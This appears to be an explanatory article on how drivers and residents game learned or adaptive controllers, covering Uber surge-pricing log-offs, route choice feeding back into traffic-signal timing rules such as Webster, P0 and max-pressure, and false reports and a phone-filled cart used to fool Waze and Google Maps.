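# How people game learned controllers: traffic signals, routing apps and dynamic prices

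## What does it mean to game a learned controller?

Drivers for the ride-hailing company Uber have sometimes agreed to switch off the app together, so that it detects a shortage of cars and raises the fare. *Uber drivers are gaming the system and even going offline en masse*, published by the University of Warwick in August 2017, describes the practice, drawing on researchers' interviews with drivers and their reading of the drivers' online forum. Software that sets fares from past data is one kind of learned controller, a system that acts on people or traffic by a rule learned from data or trial and error rather than written by hand. People game a learned controller when they change their behaviour, or what they report, because of how it reacts, and so gain something its designers did not mean to give.

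The parts of a learned controller are easy to see in a traffic signal. Ordinary signals follow a fixed timing plan or hand-written rules that lengthen a green light when a detector registers a car. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control*, Kwesiga, Guin and colleagues (2026) instead trained a signal by reinforcement learning. They let it try out choices in a simulator and adjusted it towards those that earned more of a numerical reward. The signal's observation, or input, is the number of vehicles in each lane and how long the current green has lasted. Its action is to choose which of eight permitted pairs of compatible traffic streams goes next. Its policy is the rule that maps observation to action, here a neural network that gives each of the eight pairs a probability.

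The reward is minus the sum of all the vehicles' delays, each divided by 300 seconds. Two cars that have lost 30 and 60 seconds give a reward of −0.3, and shorter waits bring it closer to zero. At a simulated four-way junction, the trained signal cut average delay by 11 to 32 percent, depending on the stream of traffic, compared with a well-tuned conventional signal. The observation doesn't include why a car is in its lane, and the reward weights every second of delay equally. Nearly all of the policy's input comes from drivers, who can change it.

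### Three channels of adaptation

People can change what they actually do. A commuter takes another street or leaves twenty minutes earlier, and a ride-hailing driver turns down some kinds of trips. The controller's data stay accurate because the car really is on the other street.

People can also keep their behaviour the same and send false reports about it. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) cites an experiment in which census-takers added a question about flat-screen televisions. On a follow-up survey, people understated their ownership by 16 percent to look poorer. On the road, the scope for false reports depends on how the controller gets its data. Kwesiga and colleagues assume that vehicle counts come either from cameras or from connected vehicles, which broadcast their position and speed. The broadcasts are open to false reports because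 they contain whatever the sender puts into them, while a camera counts cars that are there.

A group acting together can get what no member could get alone. A hundred drivers who log off together in a busy district can create a shortage that raises fares, while one driver logging off would barely change the balance of cars and requests. The group has to stick together, because each member would earn even more by staying online and collecting the higher fare. Logging off together also feeds the controller misleading data. The cars really are unavailable, so the data are true in a narrow sense, but they mislead about how many people are willing to work.

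In practice, these channels differ mostly in how much effort or expense they take to use. Björkegren and colleagues point out that people can manipulate most behaviours, but that the effort or expense varies greatly from one behaviour to the next. Each detour uses fuel and time, whereas a false message may take almost no effort or money to send once someone has found out how.

### Adaptation, gaming and sabotage

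Most responses to a controller are ordinary adaptation, which is neither dishonest nor unwelcome. If a new timing plan makes one avenue faster, some drivers will move to it, as a competent engineer would expect. They want a better trip, and any harm to others is the usual harm of adding one more car to a road. People who game a controller also seek a benefit for themselves, but they get it by exploiting the controller's reactions in a way that harms passengers, other drivers or the operator. Saboteurs intend the harm. Björkegren and colleagues mention self-driving cars that attackers can trick into crashing, and computer security has a separate literature on adversaries who corrupt a model's training data.

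Gaming is sometimes hard to tell from ordinary use. The data don't record intent, so a driver who logs off to force up the price looks the same as one who logs off for lunch. The designers' intentions may also be unclear. Surge pricing, which raises fares or pay where requests outrun available drivers, exists partly to make drivers respond to prices, so a driver who waits for a better fare is doing roughly what the designers intended, unless drivers create the shortage themselves. The parties may also disagree about who is in the wrong. The University of Warwick researchers interpret the drivers' tricks as a fight for autonomy against software that tracks and ranks them, while Uber's terms required drivers to accept some of the trips they were dodging.

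Manipulation does not always worsen the decision it targets. An exam that gets students to study changes their behaviour for the better. In their simulations, Björkegren and colleagues find cases in which manipulation improves a model's predictions, because the people who can most easily change some behaviour are the ones the model is meant to identify.

### Why training misses the response

Machine learning methods usually assume that the data a model receives after release will resemble its training data. A controller that affects people undermines that assumption by changing how they behave. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives the example of a traffic forecast that defeats itself. A service forecasts light traffic on a route, drivers switch to it, and the route fills up.

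Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, calculate how far manipulation throws off a model's predictions. A statistician fits a linear model to clean historical data and publishes it to people who want a high prediction. Let β be the positive weight of one feature, and let it cost a person (c/2)a² to shift that feature by an amount a. The shift raises the person's prediction by βa, so the most profitable shift is a = β/c, and the prediction comes out too high by β²/c. With β = 2 and c = 4, everyone shifts the feature by half a unit and every prediction rises by a whole unit, although the true outcome has not changed. For a given c, the features with the largest weights attract the most manipulation, and the error grows with the square of the weight. The calculation assumes that people know the model and their costs exactly, which drivers seldom do.

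Researchers have only begun to test learned signals for anything like this. Kwesiga and colleagues note that many studies test a signal on the same traffic that trained it. When they trained their own signal on a single pattern of origins and destinations, it coped with similar patterns but performed worse under very different ones. After training on diverse patterns, it beat conventional control even on unfamiliar traffic. But the experimenters made the changes in traffic themselves, and no simulated driver changed plans in response to the signal.

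*A Performative Control Approach to Day-to-Day Traffic Signal Retiming* (Jiang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) simulates how travellers in downtown Denver react to new signal timings. Travellers between any two places share an expected trip cost. Each day the new expectation is two-thirds the old one plus one-third of what the trip cost that day, and more people drive when the expectation falls. If new timings cut a 15-minute trip to 12 minutes and it stays there, the expectation drops to 14 minutes after one day, 13.3 after two and 12.9 after three. The extra drivers therefore turn up gradually, and a test on the first morning would overstate the new plan's benefit. Even with timings held fixed, the simulated demand and delay could swing substantially from day to day. Ordinary adaptation like this, without any gaming, is enough to spoil a rule that engineers fitted to last year's traffic.

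### The Lucas critique and Goodhart's law

Economists ran into the problem long before anyone trained a traffic signal. In 1976 Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, attacked the way governments used large statistical models to compare policies. Such a model has the form

y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ, ε(t)),

where y is the state of the economy, x covers policy and other outside forces, ε is random shocks, and θ is a set of numbers that economists estimate from the past. To compare two policies they changed x and left θ alone. Lucas objected that θ is a summary of people's own decision rules. Those rules are the best people can do given what they expect, and a new policy gives them something new to expect. So θ depends on the policy, and in his notation becomes θ(λ), where λ stands for the parameters of the policy rule.

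One of his examples is the apparent trade-off between inflation and output. A seller who sees the price of his own good rise cannot tell at once whether other prices rose too. He takes the rise partly as good news for his own trade and produces more. Data from years of steady average inflation will therefore show a reliable link between inflation and output. If the government then raises inflation permanently to exploit the link, sellers come to expect the higher rate and stop mistaking it for good news about their own trade, so output does not rise.

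Lucas granted that the models forecast well over the short run, but argued that this success gives no evidence about what happens under a different policy. *DSGE as a Structured World Model* (2026), named after a family of macroeconomic models, applies the argument to machine learning. It argues that a black-box model trained under one policy is biased under another, whereas a model that represents why people act as they do can work out how they will behave under the new policy.

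Goodhart's law dates from 1975. In the early 1970s central banks were choosing monetary targets, and each country picked the measure of money that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of the relationships between money and income had broken down, most severely for the measures that banks had chosen as targets. The British economist Charles Goodhart recalls in *Goodhart's law* (2018) telling a conference in Sydney that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control. He meant it as a humorous aside, based on limited observation and no theory. The version most people quote, that a measure which becomes a target stops being a good measure, is a later restatement by Marilyn Strathern.

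Goodhart's law and the Lucas critique overlap, and Goodhart himself thinks his law contains the core of Lucas's idea. Lucas deduces his conclusion from the premise that people optimise, and it covers any change of policy, with or without a target. Goodhart generalises from cases, and his law also covers the people who run the system, since officials who have set a target may change their own conduct, or overlook manipulation, to claim success. On a road, Lucas's point applies when new signal timings send drivers to other streets and the old relation between timings and delay no longer holds. Goodhart's applies when a signal uses queue length to measure need and drivers learn to lengthen the queue. It would also apply if a road authority moved its detectors to improve its delay figures.

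### Best response, equilibrium and who moves first

A person's best response is the action that serves them best, given the controller's policy and what others do. Suppose a two-minute detour brings a driver to an approach where the signal gives a green that saves five minutes. The detour saves three minutes overall, so it is the best response. If enough other drivers take the detour that their queue adds four minutes, it loses a minute, and the best response is to stay on the original route.

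A road network is in user equilibrium when every driver's choice of route is a best response. In *Some Theoretical Aspects of Road Traffic Research* (1952), Wardrop stated the condition that all routes in use take the same time and no unused route would be quicker. He thought this was a likely outcome in practice, though he conceded that drivers also care about comfort and the state of the road. *Wardrop Equilibria* (Correa and Stier-Moses, 2010) uses a two-road network to show that the equilibrium can be inefficient. In a simple version, one road always takes an hour, and the other takes a time proportional to its share of the traffic, reaching an hour if everyone uses it. In equilibrium everyone takes the second road, because nobody can save time by switching, and every trip lasts an hour. Splitting the traffic evenly would cut the average to 45 minutes. When travel times increase linearly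 with traffic, the total travel time in equilibrium is at most a third above the best possible, and this example reaches that limit.

The basic model treats each driver as too small to affect anyone else, so it leaves out groups that act together. Even when no driver can gain by acting alone, a hundred drivers may gain a lot by coordinating.

In a leader-follower game, also called a Stackelberg game, one side commits to a rule and the other responds. Suppose a city is choosing between two signal timing plans. On today's traffic, plan A gives an average delay of 50 seconds and plan B gives 55. After drivers adjust their routes, the delay is 70 seconds under A and 60 under B. A city that knows it is the leader takes this adjustment into account and picks B, even though it would pick A if it looked only at today's data.

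Which side leads depends on how often each side updates. Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, observe that the faster side can settle on a best response between any two moves of the slower side, which makes the slower side the leader. If a spam filter stays in place for months, spammers shape their messages to fit it. If the filter retrains every few hours and spammers revise their messages weekly, the spammers lead and have to plan for the filter's reaction. Zrnic and colleagues put the Uber log-offs in this second class, with the drivers moving first and the fare following. This is right about the fare, but the rule that turns a shortage into a higher fare can stay the same for months while fares change by the minute. Drivers have plenty of time to study that rule, so they are followers with respect to it.

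### Why a slow, public rule is easy to study

The same confusion arises with learned signals, because the lights may change differently every cycle while the policy behind them stays fixed. In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026), for example, all the training happens before deployment, and the finished policy then decides from current traffic alone. Conventional signals also change slowly, and Jiang and colleagues report that engineers retime most urban signals only every three to five years. A commuter who drives 230 days a year would pass the same plan nearly 700 times in three years, and could learn it without reading its code because its decisions are visible to everyone at the junction.

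Each of those passes is a small experiment, and thousands of people are running them at once. Only one person needs to notice a pattern, because they can tell the rest, as Uber drivers did on their forum. The discovery then stays useful until someone changes the rule. The controller's operators have nowhere near as many observers, and may not know there is anything to look for.

The common defence is to keep the rule secret and update it from time to time. Björkegren and colleagues doubt that this works where the law requires disclosure or where people work the rule out for themselves. In their field experiment in Kenya, standard models made worse predictions once participants knew how the models worked. But Lucas argued that outsiders can forecast how people will respond to a rule only if those people understand it, so policy makers who want to forecast the response of citizens "must take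 the latter into their confidence". Publishing a stable rule therefore makes it easier to game, but also makes the gaming easier to predict.

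## How do drivers adapt to traffic signals that adapt to them?

A commuter who learns a signal's timing patterns and changes route also changes the traffic that the signal responds to. If the new route then gets more green time, other drivers switch to it too. Traffic engineers have studied this loop since the 1970s, mostly in signals that follow simple hand-written rules, and their results are directly relevant to signals that learn.

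### How signals choose their green times

A signal divides a repeating cycle, often about a minute long, among the approaches to a junction. Each approach has a discharge rate, or saturation flow, which is the number of vehicles per second that can leave while the light is green. An approach that discharges two vehicles per second and has a green light half the time can serve an average of one vehicle per second.

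An engineer sets the green times of a fixed-time signal from past traffic counts. The plan may switch at set hours, but it doesn't react to the day's traffic. Liu and Smith (2015), in *Route choice and traffic signal control*, name TRANSYT, which dates from 1969, as the best-known program for designing such plans across a network. A vehicle-actuated signal, such as one running the British system MOVA, extends a green while cars keep arriving. Adaptive systems such as SCOOT retime groups of junctions in near real time, changing the share of green, the cycle length and the lag between neighbouring signals. A reinforcement-learning signal uses a trained policy instead of such rules.

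Many of the hand-written rules descend from a method Webster published in 1958. It sets green times so that every approach uses the same fraction of its capacity, which roughly minimises total delay at an isolated junction. For example, if one approach carries 0.6 vehicles a second and can discharge 1 a second on green, while another carries 0.3 and can discharge 2, their ratios of flow to discharge rate are 0.6 and 0.15. The green is therefore split 80 to 20, and both approaches run at 75 percent of capacity. SCOOT divides green time by similar rules, according to Liu and Smith.

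### Green follows traffic, and traffic follows green

Webster's calculation takes traffic flows as given, but in 1974 R. E. Allsop pointed out that they depend on the signal, because drivers choose their routes partly by how long they expect to wait. Liu and Smith write that signal designers still typically ignore this. Choosing a route this way is ordinary adaptation, not gaming, but it can still do a lot of damage.

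Two roads that meet at one signal are enough to show how drivers adapt. *Adjustment process of decentralised signal control policies with route choices* (Satsukawa, Iryo and colleagues, 2025) uses a version in which a short road takes 30 seconds to drive and discharges one vehicle a second, while a wide road to the same place takes 60 seconds and discharges two. Only one road can have a green light at a time. The junction serves 7,200 vehicles an hour if everyone takes the wide road and its light stays green, but 3,600 if everyone takes the short road.

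*Intelligent Control of Urban Road Networks* (Smith, 2009) describes how drivers respond to a signal that minimises delay for the current traffic. Suppose a short road and a long road meet at the signal, and the short road is 30 seconds quicker to drive. Drivers have settled so that both trips take equally long, with more of them on the short road, so the wait at its light must be 30 seconds longer. Because more cars are waiting there and each waits longer, the signal can cut total delay by moving some green to the short road. That makes the short road quicker overall, and some drivers switch to it. The short road again has more cars and longer waits, so the signal moves more green, and this repeats until the short road has all the traffic and all the green. Each shift of green reduces delay for that day's traffic, but together they halve the junction's capacity.

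Webster's method leads drivers the same way. The standard formula for the average wait on an approach, also his, is

d = 0.45 × [c(1 − g)²/(1 − y) + y²/(x·g·(g − y))],

where c is the cycle in seconds, g the approach's share of green, x its flow, and y its flow divided by its discharge rate. The first term is time spent waiting out the red, and the second comes from the random bunching of arrivals. Put the flows of 0.6 and 0.3 from the earlier example on the short and wide roads, with a 60-second cycle. The wait is about 4 seconds on the short road and 24 on the wide one, so the whole trip takes 34 seconds one way and 84 the other. Drivers leave the wide road, which then loses still more of its green. In Smith (1979), *Traffic control and route-choice; a simple example*, Webster's method severely reduces the capacity of a simple network for this kind of reason.

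The argument assumes that most drivers start on the short road. This is reasonable because the short road is the obvious choice in light traffic, but it leaves open how much the outcome depends on where drivers start.

### Why the starting point matters

Smith and Mounce (2011), in *A splitting rate model of traffic re-routeing and traffic control*, take two identical roads and a signal that follows Webster's method. Congestion along each road encourages drivers to spread out. The signal encourages them to bunch together, because in this model the busier approach always has the shorter wait. An even split is stable only while the total flow T satisfies

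T < s − 4B/(A·s),

where s is the discharge rate, A is the driving time that each extra vehicle a minute adds to a road, and B is the 0.45 from Webster's formula. With s = 30 vehicles a minute and A = 0.01 minutes, the limit is 24 vehicles a minute. Above it, the smallest imbalance grows until everyone is on one road.

Below the limit, a large enough imbalance has the same effect. At 20 vehicles a minute the tipping point is a split of about 82 to 18, and at 23 it is about 69 to 31. So as traffic builds, a smaller disturbance, such as a few days of roadworks, could tip the whole flow onto one road. At 23 vehicles a minute, everyone's trip would then take about four seconds longer than under the even split. But no driver could gain by switching back alone, because the empty road would get almost no green time.

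These models treat traffic as a smooth flow of drivers who know exactly how long each road takes. Watling (1995), in *Modelling Responsive Signal Control and Route Choice*, instead simulated 100 drivers who chose between two roads each day based on the previous day's waits, and who sometimes chose the slower one. The roads were equally long, but the wide one discharged traffic twice as fast as the narrow one, and the signal applied Webster's method to each day's traffic. When everyone started on the narrow road, nearly everyone stayed there. When everyone started on the wide road, only about three in a hundred ended up on the narrow one. Both patterns looked settled over 1,000 simulated days.

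Only the pattern with nearly everyone on the narrow road was permanent. From the other starting point, the system took nearly 50,000 days to approach its long-run behaviour, and in six of fifty simulations traffic had still not left the wide road after a million days. An engineer who watched such a junction for a year, or even a whole career, would mistake an effect of how traffic happened to run on the first day for the natural result of the signal's rule. A before-and-after trial of a new signal could mislead in the same way.

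### Smith's P0 rule

Smith's remedy, which he called P0, is to set the green times so that discharge rate multiplied by delay is equal on all approaches. With two approaches,

s₁d₁ = s₂d₂.

Traffic can leave the wide road twice as fast as the short one, so the wait on the short road must be twice as long. In light traffic this hardly matters, and everyone takes the short road. Both waits grow with traffic. When they reach 60 seconds on the short road and 30 on the wide one, both trips take 90 seconds and drivers start switching to the wide road. As demand approaches two vehicles a second, everyone ends up on the wide road, and the junction reaches its full capacity of 7,200 vehicles an hour.

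The rule is designed to make drivers on the short road wait longer than they would at a signal that minimises delay. Smith defends the idea with a well-known network in which drivers' use of a connecting road makes every trip longer. Adding delay to that road discourages drivers as a toll would, but without collecting money. When its fixed travel time rises from 10 units to 23, drivers stop using it, and every trip shortens from 92 units to 83.

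Smith, Liu and Mounce (2015), in *Traffic control and route choice; capacity maximization and stability*, proved that the rule works on networks of any shape, under some conditions. They treat red time as extra traffic. If an approach can discharge s vehicles a second and is red for a share r of the time, the red time takes up as much capacity as s·r vehicles a second would. With x real vehicles a second, the approach is full when x + s·r reaches s. The wait b depends only on x + s·r and grows without limit as that sum nears s.

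Smith and colleagues then define a single quantity V for the whole network. One more vehicle a second on a route raises V in proportion to the time that route takes, and more red on an approach raises V in proportion to s·b. Drivers who switch to a quicker route therefore lower V. A signal that follows P0 also lowers V, because it moves red time away from approaches where s·b is large. Since V becomes infinite at the edge of the network's capacity, a network that starts within capacity can never reach that edge. They add that no similar guarantee is possible for Webster's method.

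The proof depends on the formula used to relate delay to traffic. *Traffic Equilibrium with Responsive Traffic Control* (Smith and van Vuren, 1993) studies an idealised process in which drivers settle into routes while the signals stay fixed, then the signals update while the routes stay fixed, and the two steps repeat. With a formula from the US Bureau of Public Roads, a signal that minimises delay meets the paper's conditions for this process to converge. With Webster's formula, traditional signal rules fall well short of those conditions. The Bureau's formula lets flow exceed capacity, whereas in Webster's the delay becomes infinite as traffic on an approach nears capacity. A simulation can therefore make a delay-minimising signal look safe only because of the congestion formula it uses.

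### What P0 costs

P0 is much less attractive when the roads are quiet. Watling ran it on his two roads at a quarter of the maximum demand. It settled quickly from any starting point, but total travel time was significantly longer than under Webster's method or delay minimisation. At equilibrium, every driver uses the wide road, but the narrow road gets 37 percent of the green.

Satsukawa and colleagues explain how a signal can give green time to an empty road. Webster's formula gives a positive wait even for an empty approach, because any car that did arrive would probably meet a red light. The rule balances discharge rate times delay between the two sides, and since this product is above zero on the empty road, that road gets some green. In Watling's example, the same formula gives drivers on the wide road a wait of about five seconds at a light that could have been green almost all the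 time.

P0 can also keep drivers on a slower mix of routes after a busy period. At moderate demand, Satsukawa and colleagues found two stable patterns on their two-road network, one with everyone on the short road and one with drivers on both. As traffic built up, drivers stayed on the short road for as long as they could. As it died down, they kept using both roads at demand levels where the short road alone would have been quicker. Drivers on the wide road kept its wait long, so P0 kept giving it green time, and the green time kept them there. The result held for Webster's formula and for another that allows temporary overload. With the Bureau of Public Roads formula, it depended on the settings, and the usual American ones gave a single pattern at every level of demand. Satsukawa and colleagues suggest guiding drivers back to the shorter route as the peak passes.

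Another problem is that the proof by Smith and colleagues leaves out queues that block the junctions behind them. Smith, Viti and colleagues report in *With spatial queueing, the P0 responsive traffic signal control policy may fail* that the rule may not reach full capacity once queues take up road space, even where the roads can hold very long queues. In their 2018 lecture slides, *Dynamical queueing, dynamical route choice, responsive traffic control*, Smith, Iryo and colleagues propose replacing the delays in the rule with prices, which can discourage drivers from using a road without filling it with cars. These prices would be road tolls, which are politically difficult.

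### Max-pressure control

Route choice is also a problem for max-pressure, a newer method that many researchers now study. It came from radio networks, where it decides which links should transmit. For each stream of traffic at a junction, the controller subtracts the queues on the roads ahead from the queue on the approach and multiplies the difference by the stream's discharge rate. It then gives green to the set of compatible streams with the highest total. It needs only local information and no forecast. In 2013 Varaiya showed that it keeps queues from growing without limit whenever the network can serve the demand.

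The proof assumes that a fixed proportion of drivers makes each turn, whatever the signals do. In *A Review of Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control Algorithms*, Al Asif, Tan and colleagues (2026) list this among the method's founding assumptions, but note that real proportions shift with traffic conditions, incidents and drivers' route choices, and that inaccurate proportions may make the controller perform worse. An example by Smith and colleagues suggests that route choice can remove the guarantee altogether.

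Their example has four roads to the same destination. The main road is the quickest to drive and discharges two vehicles a second when its light is green. The three bypasses discharge one vehicle a second each and are green at the same time. The main road must have at least three-sevenths of the green time, perhaps because the town wants to keep traffic away from the areas the bypasses cross. The junction can then serve 2 × 3/7 + 3 × 4/7, or about 2.57, vehicles a second.

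Suppose that 2.4 vehicles arrive each second, and that the main road takes 60 seconds to drive and the three bypasses take 70, 80 and 90. P0 gives the main road 60 percent of the green. The waits are then 60, 50, 40 and 30 seconds, so every trip takes two minutes and no driver would save time by switching. The queues are 72 vehicles on the main road and 20, 16 and 12 on the bypasses. Max-pressure would compare 2 × 72 = 144 for the main road with 20 + 16 + 12 = 48 for the bypasses, and would start moving green to the main road.

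Drivers can't restore the balance by rerouting. They accept a longer wait on the main road because it is otherwise the quickest route, so whenever the routes are in equilibrium, its queue gives it the higher pressure. The signal therefore keeps shifting green time to the main road until it has all of it. Two vehicles a second then leave while 2.4 arrive, and the queues grow by 24 vehicles a minute. For this example, Smith and colleagues had to modify max-pressure so that green moves gradually between streams, and the result relies on the minimum green for the main road. This counterexample doesn't show how often real networks would behave this way. A related method, which shares green in proportion to an exponential function of the weighted queues, also fails at this junction, but only when demand is between 2.5 and 2.57 vehicles a second.

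P0 and max-pressure both cope poorly once demand exceeds what the network can serve. *Traffic control which maximises network throughput* gives two small networks in which each method serves fewer vehicles as more arrive, and a modification that fixes the problem in both networks.

### What learned signals assume about demand

The reinforcement-learning signal that Kwesiga and colleagues trained is rewarded for reducing delay, so its objective is nearly the same as that of the delay-minimising signal in Smith's two-road example. The better such a signal is at reducing delay, the more closely it should follow Smith's sequence, with each improvement drawing more drivers to the short road. This is an inference from a hand-written rule, and a learned policy might behave differently, but its training would not reward it for leaving drivers on the road with more capacity.

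The usual mathematical model of signal control leaves out rerouting. Koohy, Stein and colleagues, in *Reward Function Design in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control*, assume that what happens next at a junction depends only on the current traffic and the signal's choice. They argue that a signal's decisions play out over seconds to minutes, too short a time for daily or weekly patterns to matter. That is reasonable for clearing a queue, but drivers change their routes over days and weeks, and a policy trained this way gets no information about those changes.

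Even when drivers don't change their routes, learned signals change the traffic that other signals receive. Koohy and colleagues, at the University of Southampton, put a separate learning signal at each junction in a simulated part of Ingolstadt, Germany, with traffic calibrated to real data. When one signal changes its policy, cars reach the next junction in a different pattern, and the policy there may no longer be the best one. The researchers compared eleven reward functions against an implementation of MOVA, running each function 20 times.

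At normal traffic levels, seven of the rewards beat MOVA. The four that didn't were the two based on average speed and the two based on pressure, the quantity used in max-pressure control. An earlier study of a single junction had found average speed to be the best reward. Koohy and colleagues suspect that a signal rewarded for speed can't tell whether it is slowing traffic itself or an upstream signal is holding cars back. Signals whose rewards included waiting time sent the most predictable traffic to neighbouring junctions. The simulator's results excluded any car that had not arrived when the run ended, so a signal that stranded cars could look better than one that got them through. The researchers limited the extra traffic in their heavier test partly for this reason.

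Signal control becomes more complicated when drivers learn too. Bazzan (2022), in *Improving Urban Mobility*, finds that few studies let signals and drivers learn at the same time, though her own group has done so. In an earlier model by other researchers, the signals used information about drivers' routes, such as their destinations, to estimate waiting times. Bazzan considers it a strong assumption that signals would have this information. Real signals mostly count cars, which gives little indication of where drivers are going, let alone which road they would take tomorrow if the wait grew.

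There is very little evidence that drivers trick learned signals on purpose, and none of the studies in this section observed anyone doing it. Their drivers are quantities in equations or simulated commuters, each looking only for a quicker trip. This research has no equivalent of the interviews and forum posts that document Uber drivers logging off together.

Individual drivers are also unlikely to game signals much, because one car has little effect at a busy junction. At the earlier junction where the green splits 80 to 20, one extra car per cycle on the busier approach would lengthen its green by about a quarter of a second. A single car on an empty side road can trigger a whole green, but the detector is meant to do that. Changing a busy signal by a worthwhile amount would take large numbers of drivers, or someone making the signal count cars that are not there.

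## How do people game routing apps, and does it work?

A navigation app is easier to game than a traffic signal because its traffic data come mainly from drivers' phones. Since at least 2014, people who live on streets that apps use as shortcuts have talked about using false reports to drive the traffic away, and a few have tried it, apparently with little success. An artist in Berlin had much more success using phones instead of false reports.

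### From phones to routes

Google Maps and Waze, which Google owns, estimate the travel time on each stretch of road to compare routes. *Google Maps 101* (Lau, 2020) describes Google's method. Phones running the app send in their locations, which Google uses to work out the current speed on each road. A driver on a long trip may not reach the far end for an hour, so a machine-learning model combines current speeds with records of the usual traffic on each road at that time of day. One Californian freeway, for example, typically runs at 65 miles an hour early in the morning and at 15 to 20 in the late afternoon. The software also accounts for the road's surface and directness, and for any closures that local governments or drivers have reported. For roads with few phones on them, Google relies more on the historical records.

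Waze compares its users' average speed on a road with the highest speed it has measured there. A jam that slows traffic from 60 km/h to 20 km/h adds two minutes per kilometre to every route through it, so the app starts to favour routes that avoid it.

Drivers can also report what they see. Under Waze's current rules, a reported closure affects routes, but a reported crash or pothole only adds a warning to the map. According to Waze's *Report road closures*, other drivers see a closure only after more users have reported it, and it disappears once users start driving along the road again.

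### False reports in Los Angeles and Takoma Park

Rogers (2014), in *People finding their 'waze' to once-hidden streets*, interviewed people in Los Angeles who live near Interstate 405. Waze was sending commuters through their narrow hillside streets to save about five minutes. Some residents said they would report nonexistent crashes and jams to the app. Nobody Rogers interviewed admitted to doing it, although most had heard of someone who had. Whatever residents did, the cars were still there months later.

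Brasuell (2016), in *Waze vs. Residential Neighborhoods*, summarised the best-documented attempt, which took place in Takoma Park, Maryland, a suburb of Washington. Nearby roadworks had sent several hundred extra cars an hour past Timothy Connor's house. According to the Daily Herald's *Traffic-weary homeowners and Waze are at war, again*, he falsely reported wrecks, speed traps and other blockages on his street every rush hour until Waze shut him out after two weeks. "It didn't do much," he said. Traffic fell when the roadworks ended, but it stayed at three or four times its old level because some drivers kept using the shortcut.

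Nobody compared traffic with and without false reports in either place, so the evidence that the reports failed comes from the residents and Waze.

### How soon do passing drivers correct a false report?

Waze's spokeswoman, Julie Mossler, told Rogers that the next ten people to drive down the street with the app running would cancel out a false report. They don't have to do anything else. A Waze spokesperson said in MyNorthwest's *Can Seattleites reporting phony accidents fool Google Maps?* that anyone who drives through at 30 miles an hour shows that there is no accident and the road is open.

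If q cars pass each hour and a share p of them run the app, the ten drivers take 10/(pq) hours to arrive. Connor once counted a car every two seconds, or 1,800 an hour. If one in ten had Waze running, ten of them would have passed in a little over three minutes. On a street with 20 cars an hour and the same share of Waze users, it would take five hours. Mossler's argument is therefore strongest on the streets that residents most want to protect, because those streets are already full of people using the app.

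It may not explain why Connor failed, though. If Waze handled reports in 2016 as it does now, his reports of wrecks and speed traps would have had no effect on routes even if nobody had contradicted them. Waze's software can also tell when the person reporting isn't moving, and it now blocks people who report too often, first for 24 hours, then for seven days, then for 30. Groups are harder to stop because neighbours can back up each other's reports. According to the Daily Herald, residents in Los Angeles tried this, but Waze was well prepared for it.

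The argument is weaker for closures, because drivers who believe a road is closed avoid it and so can't show that it is open. For more than half a day on March 10, 2026, Google Maps wrongly showed part of the A3 motorway near Wiesbaden, Germany, as closed. Many drivers left the motorway and crowded into the city, according to the City of Wiesbaden's *False Report Circulated for Hours*. The head of the city's transport department said that Google should correct such errors within minutes. On a public holiday in May 2025, the app had shown dozens of nonexistent closures around Hamburg, Berlin, Frankfurt and other cities, according to Carsifu's *Google Maps causes 'chaos' in Germany by falsely reporting motorways closed* (2025).

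A false closure on a major motorway lasted half a day, which suggests that passing drivers don't reliably correct the map. However, Google Maps may handle closures differently from Waze, and nothing suggests that anyone planted either error.

### Ninety-nine phones in a cart

In February 2020 the artist Simon Weckert released a video of a walk he had made through Berlin the previous summer, pulling a handcart with 99 phones in it. CNN reported that Google Maps showed traffic jams along his route, although the streets look empty in the video. He got the idea at a demonstration, when he noticed that the slow-moving crowd appeared on the map as a jam. Students in Israel had already created a false jam on Waze as a school project, according to Sophos News (2016).

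Weckert's phones were moving at walking pace and their data were accurate, but the software wrongly inferred that they were in cars. Passing drivers can correct a false typed report because the software trusts the movement of phones over what people type, but here the movement itself was misleading. The empty street also helped him. Suppose an app took a simple average of the speeds of all phones on a road. With 99 phones at 5 km/h and one car at 50, the average would be about 5.5 km/h. If 900 phones in ordinary traffic were also passing at 50, it would be about 45, so the cart would barely affect it. A quiet residential street is much closer to the first case.

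Weckert said that he had rerouted cars, but nobody seems to have measured this. Google could already tell cars from motorcycles in some countries, which suggests one defence, but it had no way to detect a cart. Keeping a street quiet with a cart would also be tiresome, because someone would have to keep walking. An attacker who could send false positions without moving any phones would avoid that problem. Messages from connected vehicles to traffic signals raise a similar worry.

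Cities have found it more effective to change the street itself. When drivers avoiding roadworks flooded a bicycle route in Portland, Oregon, officials put barrels on some stretches to keep through traffic out. The publisher of a local cycling site said the apps reacted quickly. Brookhaven, Georgia, where traffic on some residential streets had risen by 45,000 cars a day, put up signs restricting turns at key junctions. With measures like these, passing drivers confirm that the street is slow or blocked, whereas they would contradict a false report.

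### Worse traffic without any lies

Most of the traffic that residents complained about came from commuters taking the quickest route their apps could find, not from deception. Researchers call this selfish routing, and it leads to the user equilibrium that Wardrop described. In 1968, the German mathematician Dietrich Braess showed that adding a road can make that equilibrium slower for everyone, a result known as Braess's paradox.

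In the usual example, 4,000 drivers travel from the same suburb to the same city. They have two routes, each made up of a wide road that always takes 45 minutes and a narrow road that takes N/100 minutes when N drivers use it. The narrow road comes first on the northern route and last on the southern route. Drivers split evenly between the routes, so each narrow road carries 2,000 of them and takes 20 minutes, and every trip takes 65 minutes.

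The city then opens a short link between the midpoints of the two routes that takes almost no time to drive. Drivers can now use both narrow roads and skip the wide ones. The first driver to try it gets to work in 40 minutes, and the others follow. Even with all 4,000 drivers on it, a narrow road takes 40 minutes, less than the 45 on a wide one. So everyone ends up taking both narrow roads, and every trip takes 80 minutes, 15 more than before the link opened. No driver can save time by going back to an old route, which now takes 40 + 45 = 85 minutes. Smith's signal rule shortened trips on a network of this kind by making the connecting road slower.

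If everyone believed a false report that the link was closed, they would each save 15 minutes. The person who filed the report could save 40 minutes by driving over the empty link.

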